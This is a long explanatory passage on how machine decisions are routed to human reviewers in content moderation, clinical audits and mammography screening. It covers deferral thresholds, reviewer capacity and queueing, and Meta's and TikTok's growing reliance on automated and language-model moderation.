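1. The platform takes 999 past posts whose correct labels it knows. For each, it computes a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
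2. It sorts the 999 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as its cut-off.
3. For a new post, it computes the strangeness of each possible label and keeps every label at or below the cut-off.
4. If exactly one label remains, the machine decides. If both "permitted" and "forbidden" remain, or neither does, the post goes to a person.

If the new post comes from the same source as the other 999, the strangeness of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. So it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the correct label stays in the set.

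The condition is called *exchangeability*, which means the old and new posts could equally well have arrived in any order. A new dialect or a new slur breaks it, so conformal methods don't solve distribution shift. The guarantee is also an average over all posts, so the system can do much worse in one language than in another.

The guarantee limits errors to 5% across all posts, but the error rate can be higher among the posts that the machine decides alone. Suppose that of 1,000 new posts, 600 get a single label and the machine decides them, while 400 get both labels and go to a person. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all 50 failures that the guarantee allows can fall among the 600, which would make the machine's error rate 8.3%. The conformal literature calls the share of sets that contain the correct label "coverage", which makes it easier to assume that the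 5% limit applies to the machine's own decisions. An operator that wants assurance about those decisions has to measure their error rate separately.

### Learning to defer

The examples so far use one value of h for every case, but reviewers are better at some cases than at others. Suppose a machine is right 85% of the time on both scams and insults between acquaintances, while reviewers are right 99% of the time on scams and 70% of the time on insults. With a single threshold of 0.925, both kinds of post go to a person. With separate values of h, the threshold is 0.965 for scams and 0.675 for insults, so scams should still go to a person, but the machine should decide the insults even though they are difficult.

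*Learning to defer* builds this comparison into training. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed it in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), where the model learns when to pass a case on, based partly on who will receive it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treated "pass to the expert" as one more label the model can choose, and devised a training objective that, given enough data, leads to the best combination of machine and expert. Such a model can concentrate on the cases people find hard and leave them the ones they find easy.

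Training the model requires both human decisions and correct answers for cases of every kind, and a model fitted to one team of reviewers may suit their replacements badly. Content moderation has a further problem, which Lykouris and Weng (2024) call selective sampling in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Reviewers label only the posts that the machine sends them, so if it confidently leaves up posts containing a new slur, it gets no labels that would correct it. Their algorithm therefore also sends reviewers some posts whose labels would help it learn, even when reviewing them has little value otherwise. It keeps at most one such post in the queue at a time to limit how much of the reviewers' time this takes.

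### When there are too few reviewers

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty k to each review and assumes that a reviewer is always available. According to 2023 figures cited by Lykouris and Weng, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts each month, or 4 million posts for each reviewer.

In the example with 1,000 posts, the cheapest policy sent 300 to reviewers. If reviewers can handle only 200, the operator should drop the reviews in the 90% band, which prevent the least harm. The threshold then falls from 0.925 to somewhere between 0.80 and 0.90, as it would if a review cost at least 1.0 instead of 0.5. If reviewers can handle only 100 posts, a review in effect costs at least 3.0, six times the original amount, because each review in the 80% or 90% band takes the place of one in the 60% band. Managers can use these implied prices to work out how much an additional reviewer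 would be worth.

Running reviewers close to their limit has another cost, which is delay. In the San Francisco power cut, requests exceeded what Waymo's agents could answer, so the queue simply grew. But waits become long even before that point, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time from arrival to decision is

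T = s / (1 − u)

where s is the average time a review takes and u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. If a review takes 30 seconds, the average post is decided in one minute at 50% use, five minutes at 90% and 50 minutes at 99%.

Real systems have many reviewers with different languages and shifts, so Facebook built a simulator, described by Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*. In one example, managers consider giving a team in Texas an extra queue that teams in India and the Philippines had handled. The Texas team has 1,660 hours available, and its work would rise from 1,601 hours to 1,653. That is only 3% more work, but the average time to a decision goes from 189 seconds to 1,343, or from about 3 minutes to 22. Spare time explains this better than workload does, since it falls from 59 hours to 7. The textbook formula would predict an eightfold increase in the wait,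 and the simulation gave sevenfold. (Makhijani and colleagues say that the figures in their plots are only directional, and it seems wise to treat these the same way.)

The same arithmetic means an operator can shorten waits by moving its threshold. When reviewers are near capacity, escalating 3% fewer cases could cut the average wait from 22 minutes to 3. The platform accepts a few more machine errors on the posts closest to the threshold, but every other post in the queue gets a faster decision, which matters a great deal if violating posts stay up while they wait.

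Lykouris and Weng's algorithm escalates a post to a reviewer if the expected harm from leaving it to the machine, over the time people will be looking at it, outweighs the delay that the review would cause for other posts. It estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. It therefore sends nearly any doubtful post to a reviewer in quiet hours, but only the posts most worth reviewing in busy ones. A fixed threshold can't adjust to the workload, so it sends reviewers too many posts at some times and too few at others.

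They also object to choosing posts for review by how close their average score is to the borderline. For example, there might be two kinds of post, with harm measured so that negative numbers mean the post does some good. Posts of the first kind have a harm of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance. Among posts of the second kind, 80% score −1 and 20% score +3. The first kind averages zero, which is exactly on the borderline, while the second averages −0.2, so the machine should leave the second kind up if nobody can review them. But if both kinds would otherwise stay up, reviewing a post prevents an average of 0.05 in harm for the first kind and 0.6 for the second, which is twelve times as much.

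In their analysis, if the machine decides everything or people review everything, the shortfall against an ideal policy with the same reviewers grows in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. With their rule, it grows only with the square root of that time. But the analysis assumes that reviewers are always right, and the evidence comes from proofs and simulations, so it isn't known how much a real platform would gain.

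Changing the order of the queue is another way to use scarce reviewers. One formula that Makhijani and colleagues tested ranks each case by the predicted probability that it will need escalation, plus a term that grows as the case waits. With a larger waiting term, fewer cases miss their deadline, but urgent ones take longer. Without a waiting term or reviewer time reserved for them, low-priority cases might never reach a person.

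### READY: how much review a target requires

Many organisations start from a required success rate instead of a price for errors. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a paper from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, set out how to find the least human review that meets such a target. Their central equation is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where R is the success rate of the machine and its reviewers together, c is coverage, a is the machine's success rate on the cases it keeps, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest.

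Sixteen agent systems each audited the same 750 clinical cases. In a typical case, the agent reads an intensive-care patient's record and decides whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the right blood results, apply the clinical standard, choose one of four verdicts (yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous) and state its confidence as a percentage. If that confidence is above a threshold, the verdict stands; otherwise the case goes to a clinician.

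The researchers used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. A threshold that just meets the target on one set of cases often does so partly by luck, so they aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing. A threshold passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence bound met the target on the test cases. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of thresholds passed with this margin and only 46% without it.

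Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But reaching a target of 76% accuracy required people to review 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's, a third more. GPT-5.4 needed more review because its confidence was a worse guide to its mistakes. On the half of cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time.

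If GPT-5.4 sent cases to reviewers at random, they would have to review about 48% of them for the system to reach 81%, the target plus the margin. Compared with random selection, confidence ratings reduce the review needed by roughly 8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and about 19 for Sonnet 5. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to the ability to rank successes above failures, so a buyer can learn very little from an accuracy leaderboard about how much review each system will need.

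The exact percentages are less precise than they look, because some systems output only a few different confidence values, which allows only a few possible thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had the better confidence ratings, but Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with MiniMax's 33.9%, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Sonnet 5 with its reviewers reached 85.6% on the new cases, higher than GPT-5.4's 82.8%, and needed less review, so overshooting doesn't explain its result.

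GLM-5.2 also failed, although it reached 76.2%, just over the target. With 375 test cases, its true rate could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%. It sent only 10.9% of its cases to people, too few for better reviewers to have made it pass.

The rule could also be improved by replacing the single threshold with a separate one for each verdict, along the lines Fumera and colleagues proposed. When the agents answered "yes", they were right 86% of the time, and their stated confidence averaged 89%. When they answered "medically ambiguous", they were right 34% of the time, but their stated confidence was still 80%. Separate thresholds would send more of the ambiguous verdicts to clinicians.

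The study's biggest weakness is that nobody reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that clinicians would get 90% of them right, and repeated the calculation with other values. In the table, the middle columns are for the 76% target, and the last column is an average over all 16 systems and 31 targets.

| Assumed success of reviewers | Review needed: Sonnet 5 | Review needed: GPT-5.4 | Average review needed |
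|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is very large with weak reviewers and nearly disappears with perfect ones. With reviewers at 80%, no system that decided any cases without a reviewer could pass a target above 77.5%.

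An operator with a fixed target needs more reviews when reviewers are weaker, because each review prevents fewer errors. Chow's rule has the opposite result, because its operator buys a review only if it is worth the money, and fewer reviews are worth buying when reviewers are weaker. If reviewers are worse than expected, an organisation with a fixed target may therefore end up spending more and more on people who add little. It would do better to ask whether the target is still worth its cost.

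The assumption of a constant h is probably generous as well, because the cases that go to people are those where the system's confidence was lowest, and clinicians may find many of them hard too. The method also gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still pass. At the thresholds in the main comparison, that rate is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could have its own clinicians review a few hundred escalated cases to see whether they reach it, which would be far better than assuming 90%.

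### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested AI support with real reviewers in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to normal reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

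In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set up so that about a tenth of scans would get each score. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software therefore decided only whether one or two radiologists read a scan, and never cleared a scan by itself. Because the threshold was based on rank rather than probability, the hospitals also knew roughly how many scans would need two readers.

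Radiologists could also see the software's score before they began. For scores of 8 and above, the software marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to switch the marks on only after reading the scan themselves. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

| Result | AI support | Normal double reading |
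|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. But finding more cancers at screening isn't clearly a benefit, since some of them might never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which are found after a screening that didn't detect them, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. These results and the last two rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström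 and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI group's rate no worse if it was at most 20% higher than the other group's. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so it passed, with the upper end just under the limit of 1.20. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

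The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Many of the additional cancers would probably have surfaced after more than two years, or not at all. The extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which fits with earlier detection, but two years is too short to tell how many of the women benefited.

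MASAI is strong evidence for the whole package but weaker evidence for the routing rule alone. Removing a second reader can't by itself increase the number of cancers found, so the increase presumably came from the marks, the visible scores and the instruction to recall the riskiest cases. A hospital that copied only the rule for assigning readers might save as much work but find fewer cancers than the trial did. The trial also took place in one region, with one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience.

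Norwegian data help show how well the score picks out the scans that need a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening. If the same share held in Sweden, a scan with that score would be about 60 times as likely as a lower-scoring scan to contain a cancer that screening finds, so it makes sense to give those scans the second reading. But only 45% of interval cancers had received the top score. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have had a single reader. Some of those cancers were too small to see or hadn't yet formed, so a second radiologist would have missed them too. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers,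 so the software has improved mainly at recognising the cancers that radiologists already find.

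## How content moderation divides work between machines and people

Chow's rule compares one machine with one reviewer, but on a large platform a post can pass through several automated systems and several kinds of reviewer before the decision on it is final. The table shows a typical order, assembled mainly from Meta's descriptions of its own systems. Posts often skip stages, and a user's report can send an old post back into the queue.

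| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | New images and videos | Copies of known files, with the earlier decision applied; everything else moves on |
| Classifiers | Posts without a match | A violation score for each type of rule |
| Language model | Some of the scored posts | A verdict based on the written policy |
| Automatic action | Scores and verdicts | Removal, demotion, a warning screen or no action; doubtful posts go to the queue |
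| Review queue | Doubtful posts and user reports | A ranked list for each review team |
| Reviewer | Posts from the top of the list | A decision, sometimes a penalty for the account, and a label for training |
| Specialists | Cases that need more context or carry high stakes | A decision on the post or the whole account |

### Matching against known files

Platforms first look for copies of files they have already judged. They compute a *hash*, a short string of data that works like a fingerprint, for each image or video and compare it with the hashes of those files. Kayyali dates the practice to 2007, when YouTube announced Content ID for copyrighted material. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which detects known images of child sexual abuse. A platform that finds a new such image will probably remove it at once and share its hash with the US National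 Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so that other platforms can find copies without storing the picture.

The comparison has to tolerate small changes, such as a crop or a lower resolution. Suppose a hash has 64 digits, each 0 or 1, and a platform treats two files as the same if at most six digits differ. A resized copy that differs in three digits will match, but an edited copy that differs in ten won't. Raising the limit to 12 would catch the edited copy, but also some pictures that merely look similar, like Meta's example of the corrected headline.

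Meta's "Media Matching Service banks" store images and videos that reviewers have already judged to be violating or acceptable, and Meta applies the earlier judgement to later copies, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The paper is by the Oversight Board, an independent body of human rights experts that can overturn Meta's moderation decisions.

When an image is added to a bank of banned images by mistake, the system removes every copy it matches. In one Oversight Board case, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and Meta removed it across the platform. Nearly everyone who appealed won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

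The machine worked as designed here, so a better classifier wouldn't have helped, but a second reviewer might have. With the costs used for Chow's rule (20 for an error and 0.5 for a review), wrongly banking an image with 1,000 copies costs 20,000. If one bank entry in 20 is wrong and a second reviewer catches half of these mistakes, checking such an entry saves 500 on average and costs 0.5. Few images have 1,000 copies, so a platform could reserve the second check for entries that start to match many posts.

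Banks also miss files that nobody has added to them. In 2024 the Board decided two cases about fake nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had added the American image to a bank because of media reports. The Indian image had no such coverage, and Meta added it only after the Board asked about it. Private individuals rarely get news coverage, so a rule that relies on it would miss most fake images of them.

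### Classifiers and automatic action

When a post matches nothing, classifiers score it for violations. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that have two thresholds, like the gate in the first section. Meta likewise said in *How We Review Content* (2020) that its systems may remove a post when they are "near-certain" that it breaks the rules.

Classifiers can also trigger milder measures than removal. A classifier for graphic content can add a warning screen that users have to click through. Meta also warns some users that a post may break a rule so that they can edit it. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered such a notice. A mistaken notice wastes a few seconds of the user's time, which is a good reason to use notices when a classifier's score is too low for removal.

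Classifiers often fail on context. Instagram's nudity classifier removed a Brazilian post that showed symptoms of breast cancer in eight photographs, five of them with visible nipples. Meta's rules allow nudity for medical purposes, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. The classifier correctly detected the nudity but missed the text that made it acceptable.

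After the Board's advice, Meta improved how its systems use text within images. Over 30 days in early 2023, this change sent reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed. That is about 83 reviews a day, very little work for a company with thousands of reviewers. The Board doesn't report how many of these posts turned out to be acceptable, so the benefit is harder to judge than the added work.

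Automated systems can also miss violations that depend on context. A Polish Facebook post showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves. The user described himself as transphobic in his profile. Most people who read Polish would understand the post as encouraging suicide, but Meta's automated systems missed the clues and Meta left it up. The Board pointed out that automated systems also decide which posts reviewers see first. A post with a mistakenly low score can therefore escape automatic removal and also land near the bottom of the review queue.

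### Language models that read the policy

A traditional classifier learns from labelled examples, while a large language model can also be given the written rule and used to judge whether a post breaks it. In principle this makes rules easier to change, because the platform can rewrite the instructions without collecting thousands of new labels. But The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta's models also learn from human reviewers' past decisions. They may therefore pick up the reviewers' habits along with the rule.

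Meta announced in January 2025 that it had started using language models to recheck some posts before acting on them. Suppose a classifier is about to remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and a language model flags 70% of the wrong removals and 5% of the right ones as mistakes. If Meta cancels every flagged removal, it avoids 70 wrongful removals but leaves up 45 violations. The benefit would be smaller if both systems wrongly classified the same jokes as violations.

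By spring 2025 Meta was also using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the company was highly confident they broke no rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but mistakes go unnoticed unless someone checks a sample of the cleared posts.

Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered around 80 languages. But a system can process a language without moderating it well. The Oversight Board doubts that anyone knows how well a model trained mostly on machine-translated English handles humour in Amharic, which tens of millions of Ethiopians speak.

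### How the review queue is ranked

Doubtful posts and user reports go into queues for human reviewers. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022), automation sends each post to people with the right language and subject knowledge, then ranks it. Facebook used to rely more on the order in which reports arrived, but by 2020 it was ranking posts by severity, spread and likelihood of a violation.

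Meta names these factors but doesn't explain how it combines them. The obvious method is to multiply them, which estimates the harm a post will do if its review is delayed. The table shows this calculation for three posts, using invented numbers.

| Post | Chance that it breaks the rules | Harm per 1,000 views if it does | Expected views before review | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral video insulting a celebrity | 60% | 2 | 50,000 | 60 |
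| Fake investment offer | 90% | 10 | 4,000 | 36 |
| Image threatening a named woman | 30% | 100 | 500 | 15 |

The threat comes last, which is clearly wrong. Its harm hardly depends on the number of views, since a single viewer who acts on it can cause that harm. A platform could avoid this error by giving possible threats to life their own queue or a fixed minimum rank. Meta says it puts posts with the potential for offline harm near the front, so it presumably does something similar.

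Ranking also doesn't add reviewers, so when too many posts arrive, the lowest-ranked ones wait indefinitely or drop out, as happened to the user reports that Facebook closed because of high volume. A Facebook product manager once told reporters that all types of violation still received substantial human review, and that the company expected to automate more of the less severe cases, especially posts that weren't spreading quickly (VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*). Automating these cases first is sensible because errors in them do the least damage, but it also means that ordinary users with small audiences lose human review first.

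### What a reviewer's decision sets in motion

A reviewer decides whether the post stays up, and that decision can also affect other posts and the user's account. It can become a training label, and Meta says its technology gets more accurate after learning from thousands of such decisions. It can add an image to a bank used to detect matching copies. It can also add a strike to the user's account. Strikes expire after a year, and an account that collects enough of them loses features and is eventually disabled.

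Automatic removals can also lead to strikes, and the Oversight Board worries that strikes accumulate so fast that users lose their accounts. The danger is greater than the average error rate alone would imply, because a classifier can repeat the same mistake on similar posts. Suppose 10% of removals are wrong and five strikes disable an account. If the errors were independent, the chance that all five strikes were wrong would be one in 100,000. But if a nurse posts five similar pictures about breast cancer, the classifier will probably make the same mistake on all five, so for her the chance is closer to one in ten. A person should review the account before the last strike takes effect.

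Some cases go on to specialists, who can look at an account as a whole. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) shows how a serious case can fail to reach them. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the images only after she complained to employees she knew. On the first escalation, it removed another post that called her a "whore" but left the threatening images up. On the second, it found the threats and permanently disabled the account.

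The Board agreed with the ban but was seriously concerned about the delay, and noted that users without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse. Meta had already restricted the account ten times for earlier violations. Neither the images nor this history seems to have been enough to bring the threats to a specialist. A simple rule that sends specialists any possible threat from an account with many strikes might have done so.

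The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, many from people who believed that Meta had disabled their accounts with no human involvement. Because these people chose to write in, their comments can't show how common this is. The Board set out principles under which platforms should tell users what part automation played and prioritise human review in edge cases. It made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot.

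### Crises: more posts and fewer reviewers

The division of work changes when reviewers are scarce. In August 2020, Facebook said automation had become even more important because its reviewers were mostly working remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic. It listed some fairly safe uses, such as acting on identical reports so that reviewers didn't have to judge the same post repeatedly.

Meta went further after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, temporarily lowering the confidence thresholds at which its classifiers removed posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, under its rules on graphic content, hate speech, incitement and bullying. According to the Oversight Board, this made Meta less likely to miss violations but caused it to remove much acceptable content. If scores are well calibrated and a platform lowers its removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.80, between 5% and 20% of the additional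 removals will be wrong. Calibration may well be worse during a war, when people post material unlike the training data.

Meta removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza based on a classifier score, then automatically rejected the user's appeal, also based on a classifier score. No person looked at the post at any stage. An appeal like this can't correct much, because the system has no more information than it had when it made the first decision.

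Meta could have sent more of these posts to reviewers, but a crisis also fills the review queue, as the power cut did for Waymo. Hiding posts behind a warning screen until someone can check them is often a better compromise. The Board accepted a warning screen for a video of hostages being kidnapped, but objected that Meta also stopped recommending the video to other users. It considers such demotions opaque, and users can't contest a demotion they don't know about.

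### Meta's changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta moved in the opposite direction, trying to remove fewer posts by mistake. It raised its removal thresholds, and it searched less actively for less severe violations, waiting instead for users to report them. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that the second change, though it sounded boring, might be the most important. Meta later reported two more measures. All four reduce wrongful removals but let more violations through, and each lets through different posts.

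| Change | Why there are fewer wrongful removals | Which violations Meta misses |
|---|---|---|
| Higher removal thresholds | Posts with doubtful scores stay up or go to a person | Those that the system was fairly sure about, but not sure enough |
| Waiting for user reports | The system acts on fewer posts | Those that nobody reports, however obvious; others stay up longer |
| Several layers of review | One objection can stop a removal | Those that any one layer misjudges |
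| Switching off inaccurate systems | Their mistakes stop | Everything they used to catch correctly, until Meta replaces them |

Waiting for users to report posts makes moderation depend on who sees them. An insult may get no reports in a group where everyone agrees with it, while an acceptable post by an unpopular person may get hundreds. A higher threshold doesn't have this problem. In April 2025 the Oversight Board asked Meta to assess whether reducing automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis.

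Meta estimated that in December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. It reported that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, but it had also taken action on less content in many policy areas. The halving doesn't prove that Meta's decisions became more accurate, because a platform that removes half as many posts at the same error rate also makes half as many mistakes.

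Missed violations rose only slightly, according to Meta's figures. Its main measure is *prevalence*, the estimated share of views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes the first increase to a spike in March and the second partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Violent and graphic content went from six or seven views in every 10,000 to roughly nine, a small absolute change but a relative rise of more than a third.

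These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because prevalence depends on how people label a sample of posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes several increases in prevalence largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work. Similar changes could easily shift measured prevalence by a hundredth of a percentage point.

The same report gave Meta's first worldwide figures for wrongful removals. More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta also put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content, which sounds much better because most of that content was never at risk of removal. If users produced 200 billion pieces of content in the quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million, or about 2 million a day. Neither figure covers the violations that Meta left up.

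### Language models take over human review

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside companies for moderation. These vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta considers machines better suited to work such as repetitive review of graphic material, and to areas such as scams and drug sales where offenders keep changing their methods.

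There is a strong case for using machines to review disturbing images, because it spares people from looking at them all day. Using machines where methods constantly change is riskier, because those changes produce unfamiliar cases. But some scams are also hard for a person to spot. Meta describes an account takeover in which someone logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless to a human reviewer, but the AI system identified the combination as a threat.

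Meta reported that its new systems reduced both kinds of error in early tests. For sexual solicitation, they caught twice as many violations as review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Moving a threshold can't reduce both errors at once, so if the results hold up, the systems are better at this task. Meta promised to compare each system with its most experienced reviewers and to switch to it only when it had consistently beaten Meta's existing systems in all tests.

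The change seems to be happening faster than the March announcement suggested. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. The Decoder's summary of that report places the replacement in 2025, before the announcement, while heise online's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, says only that it had already happened. Both say Meta plans to raise that share to about 90% or more for some types of content by the end of 2026.

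These percentages refer to cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, and most posts never did. In the first section's example, the machine decided 850 of 1,000 reported posts and 150 went to reviewers. If a language model takes half of the 150, coverage rises from 85% to 92.5%. If it takes 90%, coverage reaches 98.5%, and reviewers see only 15 posts. Machine decisions then increase by less than a sixth, but people no longer review almost any of the cases that the first system found hardest.

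Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A threshold that suits one model may be wrong for another, so Meta should repeat its tests after the switch, even if Muse Spark is better overall.

### TikTok's removals and moderators in the EU

TikTok regularly publishes moderation figures because the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report them. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, according to Social Media Today. In the previous six months the share was 93.8%.

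| Period | TikTok moderators for the EU |
|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | 6,287 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 |
| December 2024 | 5,807 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 |

The first two figures come from Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024), and the third from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. The fourth follows from Social Media Today's statement that TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of 2026. TikTok therefore made most of its cuts in 2025, when it lost over a third of its moderators. The total has since risen a little but is still 41% below the figure it reported in October 2024.

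Machines make 94% of removals, but that figure leaves out every post that a person checked and left up. People make the remaining 5.9%, which is about 6.1 million removals in six months, or roughly nine per moderator per day. A moderator who takes 30 seconds over a post could review hundreds in a day, so moderators must spend most of their time on other things, presumably including posts that turn out to be acceptable. The share of doubtful cases that machines decide could therefore be much lower than 94%.

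The removal figures are also hard to compare with those from earlier years. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok began including comments in them in the second half of 2025. Comments are short and numerous, and probably easier to moderate automatically than videos, so including them could raise the automated share even if TikTok moderated videos exactly as before.

The total number of moderators is also a poor measure of how well a platform covers each language, since a large team does little for users whose posts it can't understand. In early 2024 TikTok increased its total while reducing its English, French and German moderators, and it had nobody dedicated to Maltese.

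### Meta's test results and its employees' accounts

Meta says its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and catch 10% more real violations. But in June, employees told the Financial Times that language models were blocking or hiding harmless posts, that the rollout was too fast, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects this criticism and denies that it is replacing reviewers to save money, although the newspaper reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year.

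In November, more employees told the Guardian anonymously that automated systems struggle with context, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). Some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. One employee tried several times to raise a problem with a team before finding that it no longer existed (Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*). The cuts affected both contractors and full-time staff who handled complex cases, so Meta may be losing some of the expertise its March plan depends on.

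Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes per 1,000 decisions in every language, and 80% of decisions are about English posts. If a model makes 75 mistakes per 1,000 in English and 135 in other languages, it averages 87 overall, 13% fewer than the human reviewers. Users who write in other languages would still face 35% more mistakes than under human review.

The total number of mistakes can also grow while the error rate falls. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision than the reviewers did, but 15% more decisions, produces about as many mistakes as they did. If fewer people are available to correct them, each mistake lasts longer. Employees said it had become much harder to reach someone who could reverse a decision, even for users who know somebody at Meta.

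Outside evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 cases of alleged online censorship in the first half of 2026. Infobae gives 514 for Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in the whole of 2025, though some news reports attribute all 657 to Meta. The rise is steep, but the figures cover only cases that one organisation documented, and people may report more cases as the group becomes better known. The cases were also not necessarily all mistakes, or all decided by AI. Arab48 (2026) reports that Meta said it had removed most of the accounts in Brazil to comply with court orders or election rules.

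Even the Meta employees who spoke to the Guardian may not be able to tell why a post was wrongly removed. They said that Meta combines language models with older classifiers, and that thousands of constantly changing factors influence what happens to a post. The error could come from a language model, an older classifier, or an entry in a matching bank.

Meta hasn't published how it ran the tests behind the 13%, what it counted as a mistake, or which languages it included. It also hasn't said whether it compared the system with its most experienced reviewers or with ordinary vendor staff, which greatly affects how impressive the result is. The employees haven't given error counts or compared the same kinds of post before and after the change. The Oversight Board's co-chairs expect real benefits from the new systems but want Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict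 zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

Meta's regular reports may become less useful as a check because the company will start using AI to measure prevalence as well, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the measuring and moderating systems both fail to recognise a new slur, posts containing it will stay up and Meta will count them as acceptable. To avoid this, Meta could have speakers of each language label a random sample of posts without seeing the machine's decisions, and publish both error rates for each language.

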